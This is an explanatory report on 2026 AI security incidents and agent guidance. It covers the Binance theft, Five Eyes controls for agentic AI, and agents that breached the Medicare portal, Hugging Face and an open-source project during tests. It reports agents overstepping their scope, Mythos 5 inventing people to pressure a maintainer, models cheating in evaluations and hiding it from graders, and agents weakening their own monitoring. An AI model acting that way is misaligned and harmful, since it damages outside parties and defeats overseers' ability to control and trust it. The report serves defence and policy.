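The third statement comes from the opening of Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, although the article later gives the sequence accurately. The fourth is the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code it writes, whereas the engineer reportedly downloaded someone else's code for a job interview. That trick works just as well on people who never use AI. On the last statement, Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's account is still subject to investigation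 and independent review.

The news accounts don't explain what kind of tool it was or how the attackers used it, and the lesson depends on both. If the tool could access colleagues' machines and the second engineer couldn't, it was a confused deputy and its permissions were too broad. If the engineer already had access to those machines, the tool may only have saved the attackers some work. The attackers may also have altered the tool so that it infected the machines of colleagues who used it. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which could describe any of these three cases.

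The theft itself depended on a different system, the service that signs transactions, which involved no AI. Binance found no sign that anyone had stolen the private keys that authorise transfers. The attackers got a program into the signing service, which was also a confused deputy because it approved their transfers with its own authority. Requiring a second person to approve any new program there might have prevented the theft, even with three engineers' computers under the attackers' control.

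### Ori Segal's argument

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the new element was the victim's AI, whether or not the attacker had any. The other steps were a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Security specialists have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but Segal thinks too few have considered the models that hackers' targets use.

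Most of this fits Binance's account. Every step on Segal's list is older than language models, but the attackers could still have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or the malware. Constantin notes that security experts suspect such groups of using AI for thefts like this. The public evidence shows that the victim's AI played a part, but not whether the attackers also used their own.

Segal also called this the first large incident to put the question on the public record. That may be right by the amount stolen, but Nx was the first by number of victims. Its malicious code called AI tools on developers' machines 14 months earlier.

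The AI tool was a novel part of the attack, but it may not have been decisive. The attackers had been on the second engineer's computer for weeks before 20 October. They may have been stuck until they found the tool, or they may have had other routes and chosen the easiest.

For interviews, Segal advises running unknown code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that its user deletes afterwards, and never on a work computer. Segal claims this "removes the entire attack", which is true of the September infection but not of the one in June, when the engineer thought the download was a standard tool. Segal also observes that an engineer who suspects a fake interview can only report it by admitting to job hunting. Companies could promise in advance not to punish anyone for that. The promise would cost no money, and an early report in September would have given Binance weeks to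 act, though Segal has no information on whether the engineer suspected anything. Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but none of this advice requires buying it.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026), it was the allies' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents. The guidance came out six months before the Binance theft and covers most of the weaknesses in these cases.

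The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and to be listed in a register that the company checks regularly. The company can then see which actions the agent took, and can switch it off without locking out the employee whose account it would otherwise share.

Giving an agent a separate identity also lets a system check both the agent's rights and those of the person using it. For example, a payroll assistant might be able to read every salary, while a clerk who uses it may see only those of the warehouse staff. If the clerk asks for the finance director's salary, the assistant will provide it if the system checks only the assistant's rights, but not if both need permission. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and is asked to install one and "clean up the firewall logs". It deletes the logs because its own rights allow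 this, although the person asking has no right to do so.

Checking both sets of rights would not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee who asked the question was allowed to see the documents, and the system could not detect that part of the request came from a stranger's email.

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, no matter who is instructing it. The agencies advise companies to grant an agent only what its current task needs and to check its permissions at every request, since those granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later. They also say an agent must not be able to change its own permissions. Narrow permissions are hard to set because people often use agents for work they can't specify in advance. A coding agent that can open only one folder will keep stopping to ask for others, and a busy developer will be tempted to grant access to them all.

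Access rights should also expire quickly. Suppose a thief copies a token at a random point in its life and uses it nine days later, the time between the two October dates at Binance. A 90-day token would still work nine times out of ten, but a one-hour token would have expired. Expiry helps most when the thief has only a copy of the token, as in the second wave of the Nx attack, because a thief who still controls the computer can wait for the next token.

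Approval for outgoing data is the last chance to prevent a leak. The agencies recommend human approval before network egress, meaning data leaving the company's network, and before other actions where a mistake could do serious harm. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent would exempt its own. The check has to cover every route by which data can leave the network. EchoLeak would have sent data out while an answer was loading, without anyone sending a message. The stolen Nx data went to GitHub, where developers routinely send code, so a list of approved destinations would probably have let it through.

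Logs of an agent's actions help investigators after an attack and can trigger an alarm during one. They need to include who made the request and what the agent had read, because the action alone looks legitimate. The agencies recommend storing logs where agents can't alter them and having a person review any request to delete them before it is carried out. They admit that agents produce long, repetitive logs, which makes the important entries hard to find.

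The table applies these measures to the three main cases. The entries for Binance are the least certain because little is known about its AI tool.

| Measure | EchoLeak | Nx | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Little help, since the employee was entitled to the data | Would have helped to separate the agent's searches from the developer's | Might have exposed unusual use of the tool |
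| Narrow rights | Would have reduced what could leak | Little help, since the malicious code had the developer's rights anyway | Could have kept the tool away from wallet developers' machines |
| Short-lived credentials | No help | Could have prevented much of the second wave | Some help, unless the attackers took a fresh token |
| Approval for outgoing data | Would have worked if it covered automatic requests | Would have worked if it covered the developer's own GitHub account | No help with the AI tool; approval of large transfers might have stopped the theft |
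| Records of agent actions | Useful for finding out whether anyone had used the flaw | Useful for working out which files the agent had found | Could have raised an alarm in the nine days before the theft |

No single measure would have been enough in all three cases, which supports the agencies' advice to use several at once. However, the agencies published no tests of how well any of the measures works, and their guidance isn't legally binding. Crowell & Moring still expects regulators and others to demand more, and advises companies to keep records of what they have done to reduce the risk.

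The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use coding agents for far more than that. For them, it is more realistic to keep the most powerful credentials off any machine where an agent runs, so that a hijacked agent, or malware that imitates one, can't find them there.

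## Agents that entered real systems without permission

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, agents attacked real systems without a human attacker directing them, unlike in the Binance case, where thieves used a company's AI tool. Their operators had given them research or test tasks that did not call for attacking the organisations affected. OpenAI's agents caused two of the incidents. The third happened at AISI, during the kind of test it uses to measure models' hacking skills. All the agents were running without some of the safeguards that public products have.

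### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Early on 19 June, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

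OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

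Nobody seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it later while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

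Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). News of the breach took 92 days to reach his office, and the government caused only nine days of that delay.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to stay on an isolated network, but they reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

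OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to the research model. The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of some of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI-assisted detection system. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents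 in its own systems. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several chances to step in. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its monitoring had worked at least twice, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

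OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, halted work on the research model and locked away its parameters. It promised stricter isolation, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. The intrusion had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI was slow to give details. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's later technical report is much franker, particularly about the missed signals.

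### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents used that access against real people and organisations.

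| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

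On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub before it published the report, contacted others who were affected, and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

### Prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests

A week before that alert, AISI had warned of similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of about 14% for GPT-5.4.

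Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, probing the test software for the answer and attacking a system that wasn't the target. AISI used another language model to check the records of each run for cheating. That model misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which suggests to AISI that training methods matter more than raw ability.

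When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Cheating makes a test score hard to interpret. Suppose a model finds the hidden text in 60 of 100 runs, 12 of them by a prohibited route. Its score is 60% if nobody notices and 48% if the testers count those 12 as failures. If they discard the 12 runs, the score is 48 out of 88, or 55%. None of these is necessarily the model's real success rate, because it might have solved some of the 12 without cheating.

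A cheating run can also reveal more skill than the test was designed to measure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were avoiding their assigned exercises, but they got through a real company's defences, which most exercises don't require. Scoring those runs only as failures would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. Manual review takes time and doesn't always make a result reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

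An agent that breaks the rules while testing a company's network can harm the company's suppliers and neighbours as well as make the report less accurate. If an agent broke the rules in 14% of tests, and each test was independent, a company that ran 20 tests would have about a 95% chance of at least one violation. The real figure may well be lower, because a working network has no answer key for the agent to look up. But attacking the wrong system was one of the common forms of cheating, and in an authorised test it could be a crime against somebody who never agreed to take part. This is one more reason to use controls outside the model to limit which systems an agent can attack.

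### Why the agents went beyond their limits

OpenAI has the best figures on over-persistence. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in these discussions. AISI likewise thinks its agent simply kept looking for a way through.

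Training may partly explain why the agents tried prohibited routes instead of trying more of the permitted ones, which persistence doesn't explain. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original and got credit for it. Cheating and probing of off-limits systems both increased over training runs that contributed to the research model.

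Faulty tests played a part in several incidents. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its scope. In an earlier AISI test, which a mistake had made unsolvable, a model tried to reach the institute's test infrastructure from an outside service. Noqta describes an exercise at the testing company Irregular that was misconfigured and accidentally connected to the internet. An OpenAI model broke into a real website, mistaking it for the exercise's fictional target of the same name.

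The Irregular case looks like a mix-up, but the others fit that description less well. AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The obvious alternative for the Medicare agent was to report that the data wasn't public.

AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the harness and standing instructions of its Codex product. The tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This large reduction suggests that clear limits help a great deal, but the harness changed along with the instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

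There is also evidence that some agents tried to conceal what they had done. When someone publicly challenged code Mythos 5 had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, and discussed this openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

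It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, said it had acted with "apparent awareness" that they were, according to AAP. But AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, calls the extent of the model's awareness uncertain.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) partly answered this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

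This weakens the defence that the model was merely confused. If a model can give the right answer when asked, but reaches a convenient wrong one when the right answer would block its goal, a better explanation from its operators will not be enough to make it safe. The behaviour still isn't evidence of malice, or of any aim beyond finishing the task. AISI considers the deception a by-product of pursuing the goal, though the maintainer faced the same fake identities either way.

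Anthropic published its investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's overreach and dishonesty to be severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Both organisations found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but they disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise when they are being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside tests. However, in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

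The developers admit to large gaps in their understanding. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. The company suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

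### What AISI changed

On 1 October AISI announced that it was resuming most of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes, made with help from the NCSC.

- Agents no longer get open internet access by default. Staff have to justify any access, and finer network controls restrict what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows each run live and can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens.
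- Test design now assumes that a capable model may exceed its task. AISI had promised extra checks that each task has correct instructions and a permitted solution.

The third change deals with faulty tests, and the first two limit the damage from every other cause. None of them makes the model better behaved. AISI (2026) likewise wants test environments to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

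Restricting internet access may make an agent score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, because real attackers can look things up and download software. AISI could supply a store of approved tools inside the test network, but its staff would have to guess what an agent might need. A more artificial setting might also make it easier for models to detect that they are being tested.

### Who has to report, and who is responsible

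The three incidents reached the people affected at very different speeds. The table counts days from the first unauthorised activity against the outside organisation.

| Incident | Operator discovered its agents' role | Operator told the organisation affected | Public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | By day 54 | Day 83 | About day 97 |
| Hugging Face | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
| AISI | Day 3 | By day 10, in GitHub's case | Day 10 |

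A law could shorten the delay between discovering a breach and reporting it. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But eight weeks would still have passed since the break-in, because nobody had looked for it sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to search its old records, so a reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and review their actions. The unread email also suggests that developers need a named government contact who answers at any hour.

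Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company has since disclosed more. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, the list can't show how common such incidents are.

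The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, but it might not have required developers to report any of the three incidents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face and AISI incidents both happened during structured tests. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the reporting rules don't fit the example.

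Most other measures so far are voluntary. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance on securing test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry agree on good practice but doesn't seek to impose requirements.

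Legal responsibility is harder to assign than a reporting duty. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter the Medicare portal. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply to unauthorised access by AI. Privacy law would hardly apply to the Medicare breach if, as OpenAI believes, the agent saw no personal information.

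In AISI's incident, Anthropic had trained the model, while AISI had opened the internet connection and run the test with the filters off. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the incident. The open-source maintainer had no agreement with either organisation and would have had to work out which one to pursue if the code had done damage. If whoever runs an agent were responsible to outsiders first, and then had to recover costs from the developer, victims would at least have a single organisation to pursue.

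Australia has gone furthest towards binding rules. The Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review. It also strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.
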